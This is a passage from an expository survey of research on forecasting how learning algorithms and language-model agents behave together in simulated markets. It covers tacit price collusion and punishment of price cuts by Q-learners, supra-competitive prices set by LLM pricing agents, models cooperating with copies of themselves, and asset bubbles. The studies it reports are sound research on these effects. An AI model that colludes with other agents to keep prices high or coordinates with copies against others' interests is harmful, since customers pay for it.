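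More capable models may be harder to describe with either concept. In one game with three actions, pairs of GPT-5 and its smaller version chose the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Logit can come close to this by raising its precision parameter, β, while the maximum-entropy forecast spread too much probability over other outcomes. But *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when choices are nearly deterministic, the data contain little information about β. Suppose a model chooses between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1. With β = 10 it chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 decisions, and with β = 20 almost never, so a few hundred decisions cannot distinguish the two values. But if a rule change reduces the difference to 0.1, β = 10 predicts the better action in 73 per cent of cases and β = 20 in 88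 per cent.

### Imitating recorded play

An analyst can also ignore payoffs and train a model to reproduce the recorded joint play, as in the traffic simulators from the first section. With enough data, such a model can capture any dependence between the agents, as long as they keep encountering the same situations. But it may be useless for predicting whether an agent would gain by behaving differently.

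Suppose the two sellers have both charged the high price of 6 every day for a year. Perhaps each would respond to a price cut by charging 4 from then on, or perhaps neither would react. The record is the same in both cases, and so is the imitation. Now a new owner takes over seller 1 and considers charging 4, which would earn 40 instead of 36 on the first day. If the rival does not react, seller 1 will keep earning 40, but if it retaliates, seller 1 will earn only 32 from the second day on. The imitation cannot be used to predict which would happen, because nobody cut prices during the year.

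Jingwu Tang, Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 for a coordinator who learns to direct a group by imitating an expert. They proved that even if the coordinator's recommendations earn the group exactly as much as the expert's, an agent may have an arbitrarily larger incentive to disobey the coordinator than the expert. This incentive depends on what the coordinator would recommend after an agent disobeys, and the expert's record may not include such situations. They gave two methods that solve the problem. The first requires a record that covers all relevant situations, and the second lets the coordinator ask the expert what it would do in situations the coordinator chooses.

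An analyst can often test an AI agent, for example by showing a pricing program a price cut that never happened or by putting a language model through a series of invented games. These tests reveal responses that a market record lacks, but the agent may behave differently in the market if its inputs there are not the same.

### Predicting language models from a few decisions

The number of such tests needed for a useful forecast has to be found by experiment. In 2026, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Their method uses a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in scenarios not used for calibration. The average R² was 0.51, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the new cases, and the best was 0.70. Typical errors were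 still 70 per cent as large as those from always predicting the average, and 55 per cent as large in the best case.

That is a good score for so few observations, but it measures predictions of how individual models behave. A forecast of joint play would combine two or more of these predictions, along with their errors. Results for one model also may not apply to another. Cuhel and colleagues found that model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, and differed markedly in how they forgave or exploited others in repeated games.

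The study also examined why models sometimes cooperate more with copies of themselves. They might prefer their own kind, or they might expect a copy to make the same choice. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared copies with strangers whose choices were correlated with the model's own. Models cooperated as much with correlated strangers as with correlated copies. So they seem to respond to how closely they expect the other agent's policy to match their own, as in an embedded equilibrium, and to use the other's identity only as evidence of that match.

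*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) likewise reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models. In its prisoner's dilemma, some models received a score for how similar they were to their partner. The experimenters based the score on one of ten benchmarks or gave no basis for it. In other conditions, the models judged similarity themselves after seeing their partner's decisions, explanations or both.

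Any method that infers payoffs from regret or obedience can go wrong when agents cooperate in this way. Suppose two language models set prices once, and both choose the high price because each expects the other to match it. By the usual calculation, each has a regret of 4. An analyst who assumes low regret would conclude that undercutting was worth less to the models than it was, and would predict high prices against any rival. But the models might well charge the low price against a seller they considered unlike themselves. To predict that, the analyst would need to record what each model had been told about its rival.

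## Simulated markets of learning algorithms

Recorded play does not show what agents would have done in situations that never arose. In a simulated market, the researcher writes every seller's program and the demand function, can rerun the market many times, and can cut one seller's price by hand to see how the other responds. Even with this control, pairs of simple learning programs have produced joint behaviour that one would not expect from watching either program learn alone.

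### Q-learning

Most of these simulations use *Q-learning*, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every situation s, called a *state*. This number estimates the total profit from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, where each round of delay multiplies a profit by a discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the program takes action a in state s, earns profit r and finds itself in state s′. It then updates one entry of the table:

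Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. All other entries stay as they were. In most rounds the program takes the action with the highest entry for the current state, but with probability ε it *explores* by picking an action at random.

A single Q-learner in an environment with fixed rules will eventually find the best policy, provided it keeps trying every action and gradually explores less. Two Q-learners in one market have no such guarantee, because each changes the profits the other is estimating.

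### Sellers that remember the last prices

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 face logit demand, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. The single-round equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each seller can choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state consists of both sellers' prices in the previous round, so each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. In round t, a seller explores with probability ε = e^(−βt). In the main setting, this probability is two thirds after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million. A session ended when both sellers' preferred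 prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

They measured the outcome with an index:

Δ = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Δ is 0 in the single-round equilibrium and 1 under perfect collusion. For example, if both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.322 per round, compared with 0.223 in equilibrium and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Δ is then 0.87. The average Δ was 0.85 in the main setting and between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of values for α and β. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

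To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one round. The rival then lowered its own price, the first seller kept its price low too, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that made the cut lost more from this reaction than it had gained from the cut. When the researchers gave future profits less weight by lowering γ to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, of which the coarse price grid alone can account for about 0.12. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also stayed close to the competitive outcome.

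The sellers' coordination was specific to each pair. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners and switched off exploration, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A trained seller is a fixed response function while its preferred prices don't change, so an analyst with both sellers' tables could have predicted the drop by composing their response functions, but would also have needed the learning rule to predict the recovery.

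### Cooperation without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners that remember nothing about past play except their profit estimates. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or invest in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. For g = 1.8, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (player 1's first):

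| | Player 2 cooperates (invests) | Player 2 defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does, so a Q-learner facing a partner whose behavior is fixed eventually learns to defect. But when two Q-learners played each other with g this high, they cooperated most of the time, with brief periods when both defected.

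A few updates show how this happens. To keep the numbers simple, let α = 0.2 and γ = 0, so that each entry is just a running estimate of the payoff per round. Both players have been cooperating for a long time and value cooperation at 3.60. Their estimates for defection differ slightly. In round 1, player 1 happens to explore, and nobody explores after that:

| Round | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
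|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.60, 3.50 | 3.60, 3.55 |
| 1 | Defects (exploring) | Cooperates | 3.60, 3.56 | 3.24, 3.55 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 3.24, 3.56 | 3.24, 3.60 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 3.24, 3.25 | 3.24, 3.28 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 3.24, 3.00 | 3.24, 3.02 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3.31, 3.00 | 3.31, 3.02 |

Player 1's experiment lowers player 2's payoff so much that player 2 switches to defection, which makes player 1 switch too. Joint defection yields only 2, so both players' estimates for defection fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperation stay at 3.24 because neither player cooperates during this time. After two rounds of joint defection, both return to cooperation at the same time, so neither learns how little cooperation yields against a partner that keeps defecting.

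To learn that, a player would have to cooperate repeatedly while the other defects. Doing so nine times would lower its estimate for cooperation from 3.24 to below 2, the payoff from joint defection. With ε = 0.1, a player that prefers to defect cooperates in only one round in twenty, so this would take about 180 rounds, but in the example joint defection ends after two rounds.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link *spontaneous coupling*. The players explore independently, but their estimates move together because each player's payoff depends on what both do. Using a continuous-time approximation and assuming that both players start with the same estimates, they prove that this cooperation is possible only if

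ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 the limit is 2/3, far above the exploration rates that researchers normally use. At ε = 0.1, their formula puts the share of time in which the players prefer cooperation at 99 per cent. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. When the players start with different estimates, the path of play is chaotic, but its long-run averages are similar.

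### Learning from profits not earned

The players would stop cooperating if they could also learn from the action they did not take. Suppose that after every round each player also updates the estimate for that action, using what it would have earned against the partner's actual choice. Defection's estimate minus cooperation's then moves a fifth of the way towards 0.2 each round, whatever the partner does. For player 1 in the table, defection would start 0.10 behind, be 0.04 behind after one round, and be ahead for good after two. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if a game has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns to play it.

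John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already found a similar effect in simulated price competition. In their market, as Banchio and Mantegazza describe it, two sellers without memory offer identical products at a unit cost of 2 and choose among 100 prices up to 10. Sellers that updated their estimate of earnings only for the price they had charged ended up with prices above the competitive level. When the sellers also calculated what every other price would have earned, they converged to competitive prices, which are 2.03 or 2.13 among the 100 available prices.

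Real sellers rarely know demand well enough for such calculations. But according to Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2026), Asker and his co-authors found that giving the algorithms only the knowledge that demand falls as the price rises was enough to reduce collusion substantially.

### Correlated price experiments

Sellers can also become linked because they experiment at the same time. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed this in 2021 for a deterministic algorithm that charges the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, explain that without noise in profits, two copies of the algorithm reach the same internal state after two rounds and act identically from then on. Each seller then only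 observes what a price earns when its rival charges the same price, so the monopoly price appears most profitable. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that the effect requires sufficiently little noise. But *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that a small amount of randomness, such as in how an algorithm breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent it.

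Agents can benefit from exploring at the same time without harming any customers. In *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration*, Beliaev, Wang and colleagues trained Q-learners to play Chicken, using neural networks instead of tables. Each agent received a private signal from the device described in the section on equilibrium concepts, which was worth 5.25 to each driver. When the agents explored independently, one ended up always daring and the other always yielding, but when they explored in the same rounds, they learned to follow the signals. In a more complicated game, the agents ignored their signals even when they explored in the same rounds.

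Many sellers estimate a demand curve instead of keeping a table of profits. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) shows how correlated price experiments distort such estimates. In the two-seller example from the first section, seller 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. If seller 1 raises its price by 1 while seller 2's price stays the same, it loses two units. If seller 2 happens to raise its price by 1 at the same time, seller 1 loses only one unit. If seller 1 does not observe seller 2's price, it will conclude that customers are less sensitive to price than they are.

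Let A be the average change in the rival's price when a seller's own experiment raises its price by 1. The seller measures a slope of −2 + A instead of −2. If both sellers repeatedly estimate demand in this way and move towards the price that seems best, they end up at

p = 12 / (3 − A)

When the experiments are independent, A is 0 and the price is 4, the equilibrium price. The price rises to 4.80 when A is 0.5 and to 6, the monopoly price, when A is 1. Economists call such an outcome a *conjectural variations equilibrium*, because each seller acts as if its rival would partly follow its price changes. The sellers in Light and Wang's model don't believe this, and may not know they have a rival. The distortion also disappears if each seller observes all rival prices and includes them in its estimate.

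Light and Wang give several reasons why experiments might coincide in practice. Platforms limit how often sellers can update prices, many sellers use the same pricing software, and repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night.

Correlated experiments can also push prices below the equilibrium level if sellers observe only some of their rivals. Suppose two small sellers watch a large seller but not each other. All three run equally large price experiments, and each small seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with the other small seller's. Once a small seller accounts for the large seller's price, the other small seller's price tends to fall as its own rises, with A = (0.3 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²) = −0.37. Demand then seems more sensitive to the small seller's price than it is.

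### Linked prices from independent experiments

Baek and colleagues show that sellers can end up with high prices even when their price experiments are uncorrelated. Their sellers set random prices independently for a while, then stop experimenting. After that, each seller keeps fitting a demand curve to all its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rival, and charges the price that maximises estimated profit.

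Suppose the two sellers from the first section both experiment around a price of 3. With the rival's price averaging 3, each estimates its demand as roughly 15 − 2p and raises its price to 3.75. Because both prices rise at the same time, they are correlated in each seller's data. Demand therefore seems less sensitive to price, and both sellers raise their prices again. The correlation persists because the sellers keep all their old data.

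Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial experiments are very small and the market runs for long enough, sellers that start below the equilibrium price end up near the monopoly price. In the example, sellers that start around 3 end up near 6. Sellers that start between the equilibrium and monopoly prices end up close to where they began, so those that start around 5 end up near 5. Larger experiments give the sellers more uncorrelated data and bring prices closer to equilibrium. With finite samples, the outcome also depends on chance. In one simulated market, the equilibrium price was 0.67 and the monopoly price was 1, and both sellers experimented around 0.66. About a quarter of runs stayed near the equilibrium price, and the rest ended near the monopoly price.

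Baek and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models of sellers that ignore rivals when estimating demand. In those models, high prices required an explicit link between sellers, such as correlated experiments or price imitation. Light and Wang, for example, prove that independent experiments lead to the equilibrium price. The two results are compatible because the sellers use their data differently. Light and Wang's sellers run new experiments in every batch of rounds and use only the latest batch. The price they experiment around stays fixed within a batch, so joint price movements between batches never enter their estimates. Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting after their initial experiments and keep all their data, so the joint movement dominates their estimates. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long each program keeps its data and whether it keeps experimenting.

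### Punishment or too little exploration

Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only if sellers punish price cuts. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices between Q-learners come from imperfect exploration, because the algorithms never discover that undercutting is profitable. In 2022, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm used by Calvano and colleagues and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A practical objection is that Q-learning requires long and costly training, and Baek and colleagues cite later work by den Boer and others in which simpler pricing methods outperformed it.

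The forced price cuts are good evidence that the sellers in the 2020 experiment had learned to punish. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next round, which fits punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. Harsher punishments were also associated with higher profits. In about half of the sessions in the main setting, each seller's behaviour was a best reply to the other's, and sellers lost only 0.2 per cent of their potential profits on average by not replying optimally. However, their strategies were rarely optimal in states they did not normally reach.

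Memory does not guarantee that sellers learn to punish, though. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that Q-learners that remember the previous prices and start with a table of zeros can settle permanently on a high price without ever having tried to undercut it. Their proof uses a single course of events, in which every seller charges the same high price throughout the exploration phase, so it shows only that this outcome has a positive probability, which could be very small. The same argument applies to the competitive price.

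*Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to Asker and his co-authors, distinguishes random exploration from mechanical exploration. The sellers that Asker and his co-authors simulated explore mechanically. They always charge the price with the highest estimated profit, so they try a different price only when disappointing profits lower the current price's estimate enough that another ranks higher. Calvano and colleagues maintain that sellers exploring at random learn genuine collusion.

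But random exploration alone doesn't prevent the other kind, because Banchio and Mantegazza's players explore at random too. The difference is probably that their exploration rate stays low and constant, whereas in the pricing experiment it starts at 100 per cent and falls slowly. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1.8, players with an exploration rate ε above 2/3 learn to defect. If ε then falls slowly, they should keep defecting, because defection remains stable once learned. This may be why the sellers without memory in the pricing experiment stayed close to competitive prices.

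The algorithms' owners also can't be relied on to choose exploration rates that prevent cooperation. Conjeaud let two players each choose a constant exploration rate for a Q-learner without memory, and proved that in every equilibrium both earn more than in the single-round equilibrium. In simulations, a learner that explored more than its rival discovered the benefits of defection sooner and could exploit the rival. Players therefore chose higher rates than were jointly best, which reduced but did not eliminate cooperation.

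To forecast how a new seller or a software update will affect high prices, we need to know why prices are high. If the sellers have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, one better learner may be enough to bring prices down. If they punish price cuts, a better learner's best reply may be to charge the high price too.

### What tests of one algorithm would miss

The most obvious test of a learning algorithm is to train it against an opponent that does not learn. Banchio and Mantegazza's players would learn to defect in this test. A seller that estimates demand without looking at its rival's price would also appear competitive. Its estimates are accurate if the rival's price stays constant or varies independently, so it would charge the best reply to the rival's average price. In both cases, an analyst relying on this test would wrongly predict a competitive outcome for the pair.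 Inspecting the code would not help either, because it contains no threats or communication.

A test price cut can reveal that a trained algorithm punishes undercutting, but only if the analyst starts from the prices on which that pair of algorithms has settled. Those prices differ between sessions, as do the algorithms' responses to other prices. Calvano and colleagues report that a strategy averaged over all sessions would hardly react to past prices and would set fairly competitive prices. Averaging many trained sellers into one typical seller would therefore hide both the punishment and the high prices.

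Simulating the learning process itself avoids these mistakes, because the learners choose independently once their tables or sales records are given. Such a simulation is a composed prediction in which the models are learning rules. It requires the following inputs:

- each seller's update rule, with its learning rate, discount factor and starting estimates
- how exploration changes over time, and whether sellers explore in the same rounds
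- which prices each seller observes and how much past data it uses
- the available prices, the demand function and the amount of noise in profits
- how long the sellers interact, and when sellers enter, leave or replace their software

Mistakes in these inputs can change the forecast considerably. In the pricing experiment, extending the available prices to just below cost reduced Δ, though it stayed above 0.60. When a third seller entered and left at random, Δ fell below 0.60. When sellers started with high estimates for every price and explored only mechanically, they colluded almost perfectly. The analyst also needs many runs with different random draws, since an average can mislead when some runs end near the equilibrium price and the rest near the monopoly price.

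## Laboratory markets of language-model agents

A language model has habits from its training and can set plausible prices from the first round, whereas a Q-learner starts with an empty table and needs many thousands of rounds to learn a market. An analyst can therefore test a language model quickly before it competes with any rival. The usual tests make the model the only seller in a market or give every seller a copy of it. Real sellers will often use models from different companies, and experimenters have only recently begun to check whether the tests predict what happens in such mixed markets.

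In a laboratory, the condition for exact composition from the first section holds almost by construction, because experimenters query each agent separately and know everything in its prompt. The agents' choices are therefore independent given the record. Running the models together would give an accurate forecast, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. Four models can fill a market of four sellers in 35 mixes, and ten models can fill it in 715. Summarising each model by its results in a few tests and then combining the summaries would be convenient.

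### A model alone and with a copy

The best-known early experiment, released in 2024 by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, used GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. The researchers first had several models each set prices as a monopolist, because testing a model that can't find a good price without competitors would show little about competition. They then put two GPT-4 sellers in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each seller saw up to 100 past rounds and the plans and insights it had written down in the previous round. The sellers did not know the demand function and could not communicate. Prices quickly rose above the Nash equilibrium price.

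How far prices rose depended on the wording of the prompt. Both versions set the goal of maximum long-run profit. The first included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second included encouragement to explore and a note that undercutting a competitor may increase sales. Prices were substantially higher under the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price. Sellers given the first version already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the second version can't have lowered prices by supplying it. To test whether concern about price wars kept prices up, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced the sellers' notes with text about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market. Prices were significantly higher than in the original runs.

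Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had also done acceptably as a monopolist. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, 29 per cent ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below the Nash price. Passing the monopoly test is therefore a poor predictor of prices in a duopoly. This is unsurprising, since a monopolist never has to respond to a rival.

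The prompt can also determine the result. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that copies of Gemini Pro converged to the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise only the current round's payoff. With a different prompt, they came close to the best joint outcome. But that prompt explained why cooperation is beneficial, how to signal it and how to punish a partner that exploits it, so the result may reflect the model following instructions more than any tendency of its own.

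### Four models in eleven markets

The most systematic comparison of mixed and single-model markets is Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). It uses a four-seller version of the same logit market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers run on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, which were their providers' cheapest models, each set to its lowest reasoning level. In a short prompt, Lee told the sellers to maximize long-run profit and gave them the cost and the permitted prices, but did not mention undercutting or reveal the demand function. Of the eleven markets, four have the same model for all sellers, six have two sellers on one model and two on another, and one has a different model for each seller. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the outcome over the last 50 rounds.

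On the collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, the single-model markets scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its sellers' average price, 2.62, was so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. The same happened in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where all sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. On average, customers were worse off in the GPT and Gemini markets than they would have been under a monopoly. DeepSeek's score is an average of very different runs, half of which ended near the Nash price and half at prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

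The table compares the outcome of each mixed market with a forecast that uses only these four results, averaged over the market's sellers. The price forecasts are averages of Lee's mean prices for the single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Index, forecast | Index, actual | Price, forecast | Price, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
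| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 2.06 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 2.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2.07 | 1.55 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 1.41 |

The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual index, but they are off by 0.22 on average, more than a fifth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly profits. They are too low for all three pairs that include Gemini and too high for the other four markets.

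Lee attributes this to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing its prices. Gemini sellers always open at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fall for about 30 rounds as the sellers react to each other, after which Gemini and Claude almost stop changing theirs. Gemini's prices are still high at that point, and DeepSeek sellers competing with Gemini end up at 1.79, compared with 1.51 among themselves. Claude starts lower, and competition with DeepSeek lowers its prices further before they settle. In the early rounds, DeepSeek sellers lowered their price 63 per cent of the time right after a rival undercut them. Claude's average price was 1.59 with DeepSeek and 1.91 among copies of itself.

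The average price was lower than forecast in all seven mixed markets, whereas the profit index was higher than forecast in some and lower in others. Gemini's partners raised the index partly by keeping Gemini from charging more than the monopoly price, since prices above that level reduce profits as well as sales. One reason for the lower prices may be that sellers who chase the cheapest rival follow price cuts more readily than price rises.

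These differences are uncertain for individual markets. On Lee's main test, none of the index's seven deviations from its forecast is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The deviation for Gemini and GPT was −0.30 on the first day and +0.43 on the second. The result for all four models is more reliable, with deviations of −0.39 on the first day and −0.37 on the second.

A short trial of the actual mix would probably have been a better guide than tests of its parts. In every market, runs with a high index in rounds 51 to 100 also tended to have a high index in rounds 151 to 200, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.98.

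### Unsettled markets and unequal profits

Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds contain a price change. Without GPT sellers, 52 of 60 single-model runs and 50 of 60 mixed runs settled, so mixing models doesn't by itself make prices unstable. With two GPT sellers among the four, only 6 of 60 runs settled. The GPT sellers had a rule of staying near their rivals' prices and kept making small price changes. The other sellers treated these changes as market signals and responded, which led to further changes.

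Part of this result follows from the definition, however. After round 30, a GPT seller changed its price in 23 per cent of rounds, or about 11 out of 50. A market with two such sellers would usually count as unsettled even if the other two never changed their prices. But the partners did react. Claude charged 1.50 on average alongside GPT, compared with 1.91 among copies of itself.

Tests with copies also can't be used to predict how different models will share the profits, since copies usually settle on the same price. In Lee's markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini, the model that kept prices high, earned the least of the three that profited from high prices. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Under this demand function, DeepSeek's 0.06 lower price would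 give it e^(0.06/0.25) = 1.27 times Gemini's sales. Its margin was smaller (0.79 compared with 0.85), so at these prices it would earn about 1.18 times as much as Gemini.

The gap persisted because Gemini rarely cut its price when undercut. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. The Q-learners studied by Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, punished price cuts. The Gemini market more closely resembles price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and its followers charge slightly less and sell more. The ranking by profit changed in the market with all four models, where Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

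### Why other pricing studies differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers tend to undermine high prices, which seems to contradict Lee's conclusion. In all their main experiments, at least one seller used an open model with 32 billion parameters, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each condition ten times, in a market with a Nash price of 1.47. Two "patient" sellers, whose prompts gave weight to future profits, settled at 1.80 on average. Two "myopic" sellers, whose prompts gave future profits no weight, settled at 1.47. A patient seller paired with a myopic one settled at 1.62.

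Keppo and colleagues compare the mixed pair's price of 1.62 with the patient pair's 1.80 and conclude that mixing weakened collusion. Lee's benchmark is the average of the two single-type markets, which is 1.64 here. By that standard, mixing made hardly any difference, and averaging would have predicted the mixed pair's price to within 0.02. Averaging fails for GPT-5-mini. Its patient pairs charged 2.31 and its myopic pairs 1.05, which averages to 1.68, but a patient and a myopic seller together charged 2.00. Whether averaging works can therefore depend on the model, even if the market and the instructions stay the same.

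Other differences between sellers had less uniform effects. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Replacing one seller's model with a version less than half the size left the price almost unchanged at 1.78, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held the price up at first and later slightly undercut its follower, so a price leader may not remain the seller that earns less.

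The benchmark also needs to match the number of sellers, because the Nash price falls as sellers are added. With the same demand function, it is 1.47 for two sellers and about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Markets with three, four and five patient sellers ended at about 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51, which is 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the Nash price for each market. Measured against the two-seller price, they are only 36, 11 and 3 per cent too high, which would suggest that collusion almost disappears with five sellers. It is also hard to tell how the three sellers arrived at 2.00. This is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also a round number, and Gemini and Claude opened at round numbers in Lee's experiment.

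Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices from settling within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues argue that the two algorithms are incompatible because a Q-learner can't interpret the language model's attempts at cooperation. However, each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues found that trained Q-learners lose most of their collusion with any new partner, even another Q-learner. A control experiment pairing two Q-learners from separate training sessions would show how much of the effect comes from the type of algorithm.

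The studies also define a settled market differently. Keppo and colleagues treat a market as settled, and end the run, once the sellers' prices have stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. Lee's GPT sellers might pass this test, because their prices drift but stay close to their rivals' prices. Lee let every run continue for all 200 rounds because some markets in a pilot had changed late.

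Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) studied quantity competition and found no clear effect of mixing different models. According to Lee, they compared three pairs of identical models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with the three possible mixed pairs. Two firms each chose how much of two goods to produce, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. The mixed pairs colluded about as much as the identical ones. A likely reason is that the cost advantages give the firms an obvious way to divide the market, with each firm specializing in the good it makes more cheaply. Lee's market has no similarly obvious high price, so the models' own tendencies matter more. The study also used a coarser measure of collusion than Lee did, and Lee's results show no significant effect either when pooled (the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones).

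All these markets are far simpler than the ones where companies would use pricing agents. Demand follows a fixed formula, costs never change, and no seller enters or leaves. The prompts are short, whereas a company might give its agent sales records, rules about margins and the names of rivals to watch. Most of the models are small or cheap. GPT-5-mini's results differed considerably from those of the 32-billion-parameter model, so specific prices and rankings are unlikely to carry over to stronger models. Lee doesn't expect the ranking of the four models to last, since providers replace their models every few months.

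### Bubbles in mixed asset markets

A seller that charges too much loses customers, which eventually limits its mistakes. In an asset market, a shared mistake can confirm itself. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had language models repeat a laboratory experiment that economists ran with human subjects in 2008. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they get. The asset pays 3 per round and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so today's price is

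p = (average forecast for tomorrow + 3) / 1.05

If all agents forecast the asset's fundamental value of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98.1, so their forecast is almost right.

The researchers first filled each market with copies of one model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Of 15 models, four produced a bubble in every run, ten never did, and one had mixed results. The researchers then built a market from six different models, two of which had always produced bubbles in the single-model markets and four of which never had. Averaging those earlier results would have predicted a bubble in a third of runs, and going by the majority would have predicted none. Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of the 50 runs. Some came after 25 fairly calm rounds, so early observation was less useful than in Lee's markets.

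The tests with copies were a poor guide because some of the models never faced a rising price in them. Copies of Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 in every round, so there is no record of how they respond to any other price. Copies of GPT-5 Mini also stayed very close to 60. If both models had kept forecasting about 60 in the mixed market, the price could not have exceeded about 660, because the rules cap every forecast at 1,000. It rose far higher. As described in the first section, interacting agents can reach situations in which nobody has observed them.

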